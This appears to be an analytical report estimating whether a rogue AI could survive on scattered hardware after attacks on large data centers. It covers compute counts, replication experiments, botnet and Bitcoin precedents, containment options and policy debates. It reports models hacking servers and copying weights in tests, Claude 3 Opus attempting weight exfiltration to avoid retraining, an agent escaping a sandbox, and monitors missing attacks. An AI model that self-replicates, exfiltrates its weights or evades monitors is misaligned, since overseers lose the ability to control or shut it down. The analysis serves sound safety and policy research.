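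Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model on scattered hardware. More than 800 machines contributed, and inference used four times as much compute as training. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was a larger project of the same kind, but Prime Intellect ran it in one place. It is therefore evidence that the method works at a larger scale, but not that it works over the internet at that scale.

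### Training across a few linked campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by hyperscalers across several large clusters in different places. News about "decentralized training" often concerns the second kind. Hyperscalers own or control the sites and can connect them with dedicated fiber-optic cables, so they aren't limited by home upload speeds or by volunteers switching off their computers.

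Developers' main reason for dividing a training run among sites is that it is hard to get 10 GW of electricity in one location. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how a 10 GW run could use about a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they divide runs this way.

Such a run would be harder to stop by force than one on a single campus. If it used ten equal sites and an attack destroyed one, the developer would lose a tenth of the compute and could probably continue from a saved copy of the weights. But each gigawatt site would still be an enormous building complex with a known owner, so splitting the run would not hide it.

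### What would be left after the largest sites were gone

If an attack destroyed every large campus, the consequences for a rogue AI would depend on the hardware it still had.

Slow connections would not help anyone trying to eradicate an AI, because an AI that produces one token every 1.5 seconds is still running. A trillion-parameter model could also keep running at full speed on a single server anywhere, so attackers would have to account for every server that can hold one. The important number is therefore how many of these servers exist outside the largest sites.

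After an attack meant to reduce an AI's capacity, a count of surviving chips would overstate the capacity it had left. Gaming cards scattered across the internet might have as much raw computing power as a hall full of servers, but they would run a trillion-parameter model far more slowly. The AI could use them to run a smaller model, losing perhaps a year's progress in ability, or to run its full model on work that could wait.

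Losing the campuses would hurt the AI most by halting training. On the evidence so far, scattered machines could not train a new frontier model from scratch. A little reinforcement learning on the remaining servers might still make the AI capable enough for its purposes.

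## How much usable hardware lies outside the largest sites?

About 38 million H100e were probably running worldwide in November 2026. The five largest sites had about 4.9 million of them, so an attack that destroyed all five would leave about 33 million. If the attackers also destroyed every other site on Epoch AI's list, which covers an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute, about 21 million would remain. Given the margin of error on that 45 percent, the remainder could be anywhere from 8 to 27 million.

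No public source breaks this remainder down by site size. It includes many data centers under 100 MW that Epoch AI has missed, which together could hold a lot of compute. But a site just under 100 MW is still very large. The largest campuses get roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, so a 90 MW site could have 90,000 H100e, and a state could find and strike it much as it would a campus.

Surviving chips are useful to a rogue AI only if they are in machines that can run it. An eight-chip server is enough for most open-weight models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven of them, ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the largest needs 500 GB, slightly less than the 525 GB of Mistral Large 4. Either would fit even on the older type of server, which has 640 GB across eight H100 chips of 80 GB each. Only two of the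 seven would fit on a 24 GB gaming card.

### Clouds that already serve leading models

Developers put leading models in several companies' data centers to serve customers, so nobody has to steal a model to get it there. Anthropic offers the same Claude models, including Opus 5, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. Customers can let the provider process their requests wherever it has spare capacity, or pay to keep the processing within a chosen area.

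Amazon lets customers run Opus 5 in a single cloud region, across several regions within a geography such as the European Union, or in any suitable region in the world, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* lists separate groups of regions in the United States, the European Union and Japan for the slightly older Opus 4.6. Google also pools its capacity for Claude across several American regions and several European ones, as its engineer Tao Li explains.

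These lists allow a cautious minimum, because a provider needs at least two regions to move requests around within a group. Amazon must therefore run Claude in at least six regions (two each in the United States, the European Union and Japan), and Google in at least four. That makes at least ten regions, not counting Microsoft or the SpaceX campuses that Anthropic rents. The true number is probably much higher. However, a region where customers can order a model doesn't necessarily hold its weights, since the provider may send the requests elsewhere.

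OpenAI's models are dispersed in the same way. In August 2026 Amazon began routing requests for them across regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies' own sales of Claude add about a quarter to the compute Anthropic uses, which would have been about 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

Destroying the largest campuses would leave the leading closed models running in ordinary cloud regions. Identifiable companies would still own all of those copies and could turn them off. Open-weight models are harder to track because any company can serve them without telling the developer. According to Liu and colleagues, open-weight models handled about a third of all text in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers.

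### Smaller clouds, companies and universities

Owners other than the five hyperscalers had 29 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold. Chinese companies had bought a little over 1 million of these through official channels, and SpaceXAI had about 550,000.

The most important of the other owners are probably the neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names CoreWeave as the largest, with 850 MW of active data center capacity, and Epoch thinks CoreWeave owned more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Other large neoclouds include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are at least dozens more. Ordinary companies also buy servers to keep their data private, and government laboratories and universities buy them for research. Epoch has no breakdown of how much each group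 owns.

Governments are adding to this hardware. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, so they overlap with the neoclouds. The European think tank interface describes a plan for 19 "AI factories" to serve researchers and small firms, each with up to 25,000 H100e. Together they could have up to 475,000 H100e, though their addresses are known.

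Smuggled chips are the least documented. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's compute, but it doesn't add to the total. Nvidia sold these chips before they were diverted, so the sales figures presumably already include them under other owners.

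Two large cases account for about nine tenths of the smuggled chips in public allegations. But some sellers told journalists they handled only dozens of chips a month. The smuggled chips may therefore be in a few big data centers, many small ones, or both. Their users know where they are, and the Chinese government may too, but a foreign attacker might not.

Subtracting the Chinese companies, SpaceXAI, at least 550,000 H100e for CoreWeave and the smuggled chips leaves roughly 3 million H100e, or 15 percent of the world total. These belong to smaller clouds, companies, universities and laboratories. Most of the chips are probably in servers that meet the minimum for hosting a trillion-parameter model, though a university department may have machines with only two or four chips. Some of the 3 million are in large buildings, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on what small owners have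 than an estimate. It also excludes the hyperscalers' own smaller sites.

Public records of individual clusters cover only a fraction of this hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a count by an investment firm, found 460,904 chips of the H100's generation in known clusters. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million such chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the count equals about a sixth of that year's sales.

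Rental marketplaces, where owners rent out spare servers or single graphics cards by the hour, are even harder to measure, and their total size is unknown. A machine listed there may belong to a neocloud, a university or an individual, so the marketplaces overlap with every other group.

### What one percent would amount to

Even a tiny share of the world's compute could run many copies of a large model. Suppose that 1 percent of the 38 million H100e is in small sites, that all of it is in eight-chip servers with 141 GB per chip, and that each server runs one copy of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. These chips have the same speed rating as an H100, so each server counts as 8 H100e:

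38,000,000 × 0.01 ÷ 8 = 47,500 servers, and as many copies.

The 1 percent share is an assumption, so the table also gives results for 0.1 and 10 percent. A closed model five times the size would need three servers in the same place. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters, needs only two chips.

| Share of compute in small sites | Eight-chip servers | Copies of a trillion-parameter model | Copies of a model five times larger | Copies of a 122-billion-parameter model |
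|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 1,600 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 15,800 | 190,000 |
| 10% | 475,000 | 475,000 | 158,000 | 1,900,000 |

If all the small sites had Nvidia's newer B200s, which count as about 2.3 H100e each, the middle row would fall to about 21,000 servers. But one copy can do several jobs at once. An eight-chip H100 server running Llama 3.1 405B with long inputs produced 370 tokens a second in total, which could keep about 25 agents working at 15 tokens a second each.

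The number of places an attacker would have to hit is even less certain. If the small sites had a megawatt each, 380 of them would hold all 380,000 H100e. At the other extreme, each of the 47,500 servers could be in a different room.

These figures show how many copies the hardware could run, not how much of that hardware a rogue AI could obtain. The servers already have owners, who mostly use them for something else. If the AI obtained 1 percent of the 47,500, it would have 475 hosts. Even if each had only an independent 1 percent chance of surviving an attack, at least one would almost certainly survive.

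Even before any attack, 475 eight-chip servers would give the AI only 3,800 H100e, about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, renting all 475 servers would cost between $83 million and $133 million a year.

### Gaming PCs, laptops and phones

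Epoch AI's totals leave out the many gaming cards, but most of these have too little memory, and the rest are often switched off or busy. The figures in this example are guesses. If 3 percent of a million gaming PCs have a card with at least 24 GB of memory, that leaves 30,000. If each is on for eight hours a day, about 10,000 are on at any time. If half of those are running a game, or have owners who notice the noise and heat and stop the AI's work, the AI has 5,000.

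Each of the 5,000 PCs could run a separate copy of a 32-billion-parameter model. To run a trillion-parameter model, the AI would have to link them in groups of about 30. That would allow at most 166 copies, each producing one token every second and a half. If each PC in a group stays on for eight hours, one will drop out every 16 minutes on average. Sending the lost PC's part of the weights to a replacement from another home takes about 40 minutes, so the group would lose machines faster than it could replace them unless it kept spares ready.

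Home upload speeds would also slow the AI's spread. At 60 megabits a second, sending a 16 GB model from one home to another takes about 36 minutes. The full 525 GB of Mistral Large 4 would take over 19 hours.

A few expensive laptops have enough memory for a mid-sized model, but most laptops do not, and phones have even less. If each phone could spare 4 GB, running Mistral Large 4 would take 132 phones. With a delay of 50 milliseconds between phones, each token would take about 6.6 seconds, and the batteries would soon run down.

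Folding@home is the best evidence of what home computers can do when their owners volunteer them. At its peak in the spring of 2020, about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million CPU cores ran its protein simulations, many of them for COVID-19 research. Its public counter showed about 2.4 exaflops (2.4 × 10^18 operations a second), but its researchers later gave a more conservative figure of about 1 exaflop. About 15,000 H100s could match that at the same numerical precision, and Colossus 2 alone has nearly a hundred times that many H100e.

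Folding@home's work was also easier to spread across many computers than running a large model is, because each computer had a separate piece and a slow or missing machine delayed only its own. Participation fell sharply after the first months of the pandemic, even though nobody was trying to shut the project down.

Criminals and spies have hacked even more devices than Folding@home attracted, but most are too weak to run a useful model. In December 2025, the security firm XLab measured Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hacked devices under one controller) of about 1.8 million devices, mainly cheap television boxes. These boxes can relay traffic or flood a website, but they have at most a few gigabytes of memory, so none of the 1.8 million could host even a 27-billion-parameter model.

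The published sizes of botnets can also exaggerate how many devices their operators control at one time. In 2024, American and allied agencies reported that the Raptor Train botnet of routers, cameras and storage devices had over 260,000 members. Its operators' database listed more than 1.2 million devices, including some they no longer controlled. The 911 S5 botnet consisted of home computers, which are more promising hosts. The US Justice Department linked it to 19 million internet addresses, but one computer can have many addresses over several years. Nobody has published how many of the computers had a good graphics card.

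### What AI systems have done in replication tests

Other people's hardware helps a rogue AI only if the AI can get its weights running there. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data center chip. They started it on a rented machine in Canada with one instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States that the researchers had made vulnerable and set up a working copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the test.

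Many other attempts failed. Against the first type of target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33 percent of the runs it didn't refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19 percent, and in only 9 and 6 percent against the second and third types. It also refused 77 of its 124 runs against the first type, so its overall success rate there was about 7 percent.

Closed models have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Neither could copy its own weights, which only Anthropic and its cloud partners hold, so both copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B. A closed model that went rogue could likewise set up a weaker open-weight model to continue its work, although that model might not share its aims.

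Copying took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a tenth of the attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double about every seven hours and pass a thousand in roughly three days. Growth would stop when there were no more suitable machines, which could happen much sooner. The targets in the experiment each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, and the researchers told the model where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips. Only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have such chips.

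A model succeeds at copying itself more often when it doesn't have to break into the target. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the older Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 percent of attempts when it already had access. An AI that can pay for a server or persuade someone to lend it one might therefore spread more reliably than one that has to hack every host.

Britain's AI Security Institute has found similar progress in tests of the separate skills. Air and colleagues report that the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks in the institute's RepliBench tests. But a model that had a 60 percent chance of completing each of the four parts of replication, independently of the others, would complete all four only 13 percent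 of the time.

A model's ability to replicate also doesn't show that it would try. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication, but other researchers have provoked something close to one. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training.

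### Incidents in 2026

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved AI agents acting on outside systems, and published accounts do not describe any weights leaving the developers' hardware. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited real software flaws and escaped from a restricted test environment. Air and colleagues note that this involved no transfer of weights and no replication. The July break-in at Hugging Face was more serious because it affected another company's systems, but the accounts describe OpenAI's agents operating those systems remotely, not installing OpenAI's models on them.

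The developer can still stop such an agent everywhere by shutting the model down. The agent may leave behind programs that keep running, but they can't plan or adapt without the model. The developer can no longer stop the agent this way once a complete copy of the weights is running on someone else's machine.

An agent that has broken into a server with suitable chips can also download an open-weight model from Hugging Face. Some of the agents in Air and colleagues' experiment did this on their own initiative instead of copying the weights from the first machine. An incident could therefore leave an independent AI running on outside hardware even if the developer's own weights were never copied.

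## Could people find and disable an AI spread over many machines?

People can clear a rogue AI from machines outside its developer's control, but it can move to others in the meantime. Infections that people can catch more than once behave much the same way. Epidemiologists describe these infections with a simple equation, and IBM researchers applied similar models to computer viruses in 1991.

### Removal against re-spread

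Let I be the number of machines the AI is using and N the number it could use, including those it already has. β (beta) is the number of new machines that each machine in use adds per day while free machines are plentiful. δ (delta) is the share of the machines in use that people clear each day. The number in use then changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI.

The first part is the spread, which slows as free machines run out, and the second part is the removal. If δ is greater than β, the AI loses machines faster than it can gain them, and it dies out. If β is greater, the AI settles at the point where gains and losses balance, when its share of the N machines is

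1 − δ/β.

Suppose N is 10,000, β is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. Each machine in use adds another every ten days, and people take 20 days on average to find and clear it. The AI settles at 5,000 machines, half the total.

If defenders then clear 90 percent of those in a single day and return to their usual pace, the remaining 500 grow back to 4,500 in about three months. Destroying the 4,500 machines instead of clearing them would have a more lasting effect, because nobody could use them again. N would fall to 5,500, and the AI would settle at 2,750 machines. Protecting any 4,500 of the 10,000 machines would have the same long-term result without destroying anything.

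| Change | N | β | δ | Machines in use in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Half the machines protected | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2,500 |
| Removal 40% faster | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3,000 |
| Spread 40% slower | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1,667 |
| Spread 60% slower | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |

Lowering N or β can also take less work than clearing machines, because defenders have to find each machine before they can clear it, and they have to keep doing so every day. One patch to a widely used program can protect thousands of machines that nobody has inspected.

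The rates in this example are invented, and the real ones could be much worse for the defenders. If each copy made one attempt an hour and a tenth of the attempts succeeded, as in the earlier example based on Air and colleagues' experiment, β would be 2.4 a day, and people would have to clear each machine within ten hours on average for the AI to die out. The targets in that experiment were deliberately weak, so this is close to a worst case. But a low success rate doesn't guarantee slow spread. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying until one worked.

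The equation also treats all machines as equally easy to find. In practice, people would probably find the obvious ones first, so δ would fall as the AI shrank. An AI using thousands of machines also attracts more attention than one using ten. And the equation doesn't count weights stored on a disk, which someone could use to restart the AI after the last running copy was gone.

### Botnets that came back

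Police and security companies have years of experience with this kind of contest from fighting botnets. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, which had infected more than 1.6 million computers since April 2020, according to the US Justice Department. They then sent the infected computers a program set to remove Emotet on April 25. Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines.

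Emotet had central servers that police could seize. GameOver Zeus was harder to attack because its 500,000 to 1 million infected computers passed instructions to each other. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners still took control of it by redirecting the infected computers to substitute servers. This worked on all of them because they ran the same software. A new version appeared within six weeks, but it was much smaller and its computers could no longer pass instructions to each other.

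Clearing machines one by one can be very slow even when nobody is resisting. In 2009, security companies cut the Conficker botnet off from its operators, who then abandoned it. Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected, according to researchers at Delft University of Technology. Owners cleaned up their computers even more slowly than people replaced old Windows XP machines, and national cleanup campaigns made no visible difference.

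An AI with a complete copy of its weights on every host would be harder to stop than these botnets in one way, because seizing a central server would not disable the copies. However, it would need much better hardware. Conficker cost the owner of a home computer almost nothing, so it was easy to ignore. An eight-chip server uses around 10 kilowatts and, at the prices Air and colleagues cite, would rent for $20 to $32 an hour. An owner who couldn't use one for a year would lose $175,000 to $280,000 in rent, and would be much more likely to investigate.

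### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

What happened to Bitcoin miners in 2021 is better evidence than botnets of what a government can do to hardware whose owners want to keep it running, because miners mostly own their machines, while botnet operators secretly use other people's. Miners earn new coins by running specialized computers, and anyone can estimate the combined speed of these computers from public records.

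In April 2021 about 46 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining was in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The government announced a crackdown in May, and provinces ordered mines to close. Worldwide mining power fell from about 180 exahashes a second (1.8 × 10^20 calculations) in mid-May to about 90 in early July. It recovered to its earlier level by the end of the year.

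China's orders halved a worldwide computing network in about seven weeks. No military strike on data centers has come close to that. But the orders applied only in China, and miners shipped their machines abroad or expanded elsewhere. The American share rose from about 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August. Some miners also seem to have stayed in China. The Cambridge center's estimate of the Chinese share fell to zero in July and August but rose to 22 percent in September, and its researchers thought many miners had been working covertly.

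A rogue AI would need human help to ship its servers to Texas, but it could sometimes send its weights over the internet to machines already there instead. A national ban on unregistered AI servers would therefore reduce N in that country, though the AI could survive in countries whose governments did nothing.

### Nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AIs

Measures that affect only one country would miss the AI's machines elsewhere, so Vermeer looked for measures that would work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly, without other countries' help. He left out strikes on power and computing sites because a "cursory" look suggested that they would be hard to carry out worldwide. He also left out cutting power to individual data centers, although he considers such local measures likely to be critical to any overall strategy. His paper therefore shows only that attacking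 data centers would probably not reach an AI spread around the world, not that such attacks would be useless.

The most drastic measure he considers is exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics by inducing high voltages in wires. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

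Even then, the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. Nobody could be sure of the effect without setting off a real pulse. The electricity grid is more exposed, so people might lose the power, communications and computers they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

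Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The largest network companies could stop directing traffic to each other's networks. Most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and the government would need control of nearly all of them at once.
- The organizations that run the top level of the internet's address book could shut it down. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the entries, so most lookups would work for about another day, and a capable AI might manage without the address book.
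- Workers could physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as many private links and satellites.

Vermeer thinks that disconnecting a few major exchange points could still disrupt most traffic. He relies partly on an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of internet traffic passed through one Virginia county in 2016, which is a version of the unsupported claim about Northern Virginia.

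An internet shutdown would also have to last for months. If a perfect shutdown reduced β to zero in the earlier example, and people went on clearing 5 percent of the AI's machines a day, it would take about 170 days for 5,000 machines to fall to one. People would have to do this without the internet, while the shutdown disrupted payments, hospitals and supplies.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other AI systems after the rogue AI. What he calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing capacity, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. In the equation, the vermin would lower N and the hunter would raise δ. The hunter might have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But the hunter would have to be a capable hacker that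 acted very independently, and Vermeer doubts that people could give it enough freedom to win while keeping it under control.

He considers these AI tools more promising than the other options, though still highly speculative. He concludes that existing technical means are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes preventing the spread all the more important. He also recommends that governments make plans with each other before a crisis, so that they can respond together with many local measures and no country has to attempt a global one alone.

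### Stopping the AI from coming back

Even a successful shutdown might help only temporarily. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between containing an AI, so that it can no longer act freely, and neutralizing it, so that it can't return. If people restore the networks and data centers before neutralizing the AI, they face roughly the same problem again.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident, since more severe incidents justify measures that do more harm to society. The mildest measures affect at most a single data center. The next class includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the internet, and the most severe includes shutting down power and industry, which could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care. For a short period after an AI escapes, it may still rely on a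 few machines that people can identify, and a mild measure might then be enough.

The AI could return later if it had left copies of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program to restart it when conditions improved. Gruetzemacher admits that an AI running across such devices could be extremely slow, but it could still look for better hardware. He thinks the only sure way to prevent a return is to keep some of the containment measures in place indefinitely or to replace the affected network and computing equipment. He doubts that people would do this unless the damage had already been close to existential.

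### Means that destroy nothing

Many less drastic measures are available, and most of them work only on some of the hardware:

| Measure | Hardware it reaches | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Any machine with a known owner | An owner who knows the AI is there |
| Closing accounts | Rented servers and graphics cards | Cloud companies and rental marketplaces in every country involved |
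| Repairing software | Machines that share a known flaw | The software's maker, and owners who install the update |
| Chip records | Data center chips | Manufacturers, resellers and later owners |
| Location checks | Newer chips with suitable software or circuits | Manufacturers, owners and governments |

Developers can act fastest on their own machines. Axios reports that an automated monitor at OpenAI now alerts staff when an agent behaves dangerously, and staff must pause the agent within 30 minutes unless they find it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But such monitors can miss things. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, and the monitor never caught half of them and reliably caught only eight.

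Cloud companies and rental marketplaces can close the AI's accounts and check customers' identities to make new ones harder to open. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists passing identity checks among the main things that AI models still couldn't do reliably when trying to replicate. Models have improved since then, and a company that hardly checks its customers gets little protection from this weakness. Someone also has to tell each company which account to close. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents spread among many organizations, nobody has the authority to shut all of them down. The organization that first deployed them may believe it has already shut them all down.

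A software patch can stop an AI from breaking into machines through a particular flaw, but neglected servers may never receive the patch. Patching also doesn't stop an AI from renting machines.

Chip records could help investigators find servers with no known owner. They would help little with gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone. Records also go out of date when chips change hands, as happened with the hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled into China.

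A location check can reveal that a chip is not at its recorded location. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometers away. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is doing, so a university server that an AI has hacked would still pass, because it hasn't moved.

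In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a stronger control: chips would run only with a valid license, so the authorities could disable a chip by refusing to renew its license. Axios notes that existing versions of this technology would need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all advanced chips included it. The control also wouldn't affect chips already sold. But if the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would make up only about 38 percent of the stock after one year and 15 percent after two.

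### Playing out an AI crisis at RAND

These measures require people to agree on what is happening and who should act. RAND tested how American officials and experts might do this in a two-hour exercise called *Robot Insurgency*, which it ran four times with different participants, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

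In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, robots and drones and disrupted water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

While participants were still unsure who was responsible, they chose measures that would make sense in any case: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The right policy toward China, however, depended on who was responsible. A Chinese attack might require the United States to mobilize against China, whereas a rogue AI would require the two countries to work together quickly to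 secure their networks.

In every run, once participants knew they were facing an AI, they wanted to attack it but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They had no list of which systems to unplug first and no reliable way to shut down specific ones. They also lacked backups for essential services, a prepared channel to the Chinese government, and experts who could quickly analyze the AI. In one run, participants realized that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate a response.

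Participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that civilians might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, partly because in the scenario the AI had already spread worldwide before they knew it existed. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would find they lacked in a crisis than of whether an AI could spread that far undetected.

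Somani and colleagues' recommendations would fill some of these gaps. They found that AI companies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on warning signs and track computing resources, and developers to rehearse their response to a warning. They say governments should consider making companies report dangerous incidents, and should protect employees who disclose them. They also want developers to prepare containment measures they can use quickly, because these may no longer work once an AI controls substantial resources.

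### Worn-out chips and new ones

Even if nobody found an AI's last machines, the hardware would eventually wear out. Meta reported that in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work 220 times. At that rate, if every fault ruined a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year, and half would be gone after about seven years. Many such faults don't ruin the chip, and running a model may strain chips less than training does, so they might well last longer.

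Wear is far too slow to help in an emergency. A loss of 9 percent a year is about 0.025 percent a day, one two-hundredth of the removal rate in the earlier example. Over a decade, though, the AI would need replacements and people to install them.

The supply of new chips is much more concentrated than the existing stock. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors sold outside China, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory those processors need. If governments made sure new chips went only to owners they could check, a rogue AI would have to rely on older ones. It might get plenty of those when data centers sold their old equipment.

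An AI that acquired no new chips would also fall behind. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the AI's share would shrink to about one eighteenth of its original size in three years. It could partly make up for this by running more efficient models on the same hardware.

### Would it be "unkillable"?

Researchers disagree about whether people could eliminate a rogue AI with roughly human abilities, and about how much it would matter if they couldn't. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, calls such an AI "unkillable" once it can earn money, copy itself and adapt to avoid detection. Segerie argues that it could spread again if it survived in just one place, and that even if every large cloud company restarted its machines, someone could download the model and run it again. Segerie estimates a 60 percent chance that fully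 adaptive AIs would start a gradual, irreversible loss of human control, but gives no calculation.

A commenter on Segerie's post accepts that superintelligent AIs could do this but doubts that AIs near the human level would be a great threat. They would have to operate on the fringes of society while people hunted them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The commenter is more worried about untrustworthy models that companies deliberately use for sensitive tasks.

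Developers' safety rules have moved closer to the sceptics' view. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate themselves, but had dropped that threshold by 2026. OpenAI still studies this ability but no longer makes releases depend on it.

Even if most of the sceptical reply is right, people might not find every copy. States have often failed to eliminate hacker groups and insurgencies completely, despite enormous efforts. Rogue AIs working in small, separate groups might survive in the same way, even if governments kept them away from nearly all of the world's chips. They would then be a lasting nuisance or danger, but would not compete on equal terms with companies that had millions of H100e.

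Part of the dispute is whether a rogue AI could earn enough to rent its servers. An eight-chip server costs $20 to $32 an hour to rent, so if it runs 25 agents, each must earn about a dollar an hour to cover the rent. That seems easy for an AI that can do skilled work. But lawful AI companies sell the same kind of work from more efficient data centers, and they may push the price too low for the rogue AI to cover its rent. It could turn to crime instead, but that would be more likely to attract the police.

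A small surviving group of rogue AIs would become more dangerous if governments slowed down lawful AI development, because the group could keep improving while companies were held back. Sceptics answer that governments able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to restrict the supply of chips to rogue AIs. But governments would find it much easier to stop AI companies, which have offices, employees and known data centers, than to track down the last few servers.

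## Should AI compute be kept concentrated so that it can be shut down?

A rogue AI has fewer places to run if governments know where the world's AI chips are and can reach them. Some researchers therefore want to keep those chips in large, visible sites that people could inspect, switch off or, as a last resort, attack. In 2023 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But an enemy could attack the same sites to disable AI systems that hospitals, banks and armed forces use lawfully.

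### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states have good reason to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that saw a rival about to build it might fear being dominated, or fear that the rival would lose control of the AI. It could respond by disrupting the project. If every state expects this, racing ahead becomes much less attractive. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

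The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works differently. The threat is to break a rival's project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on anyone surviving a first strike or on the victim learning who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

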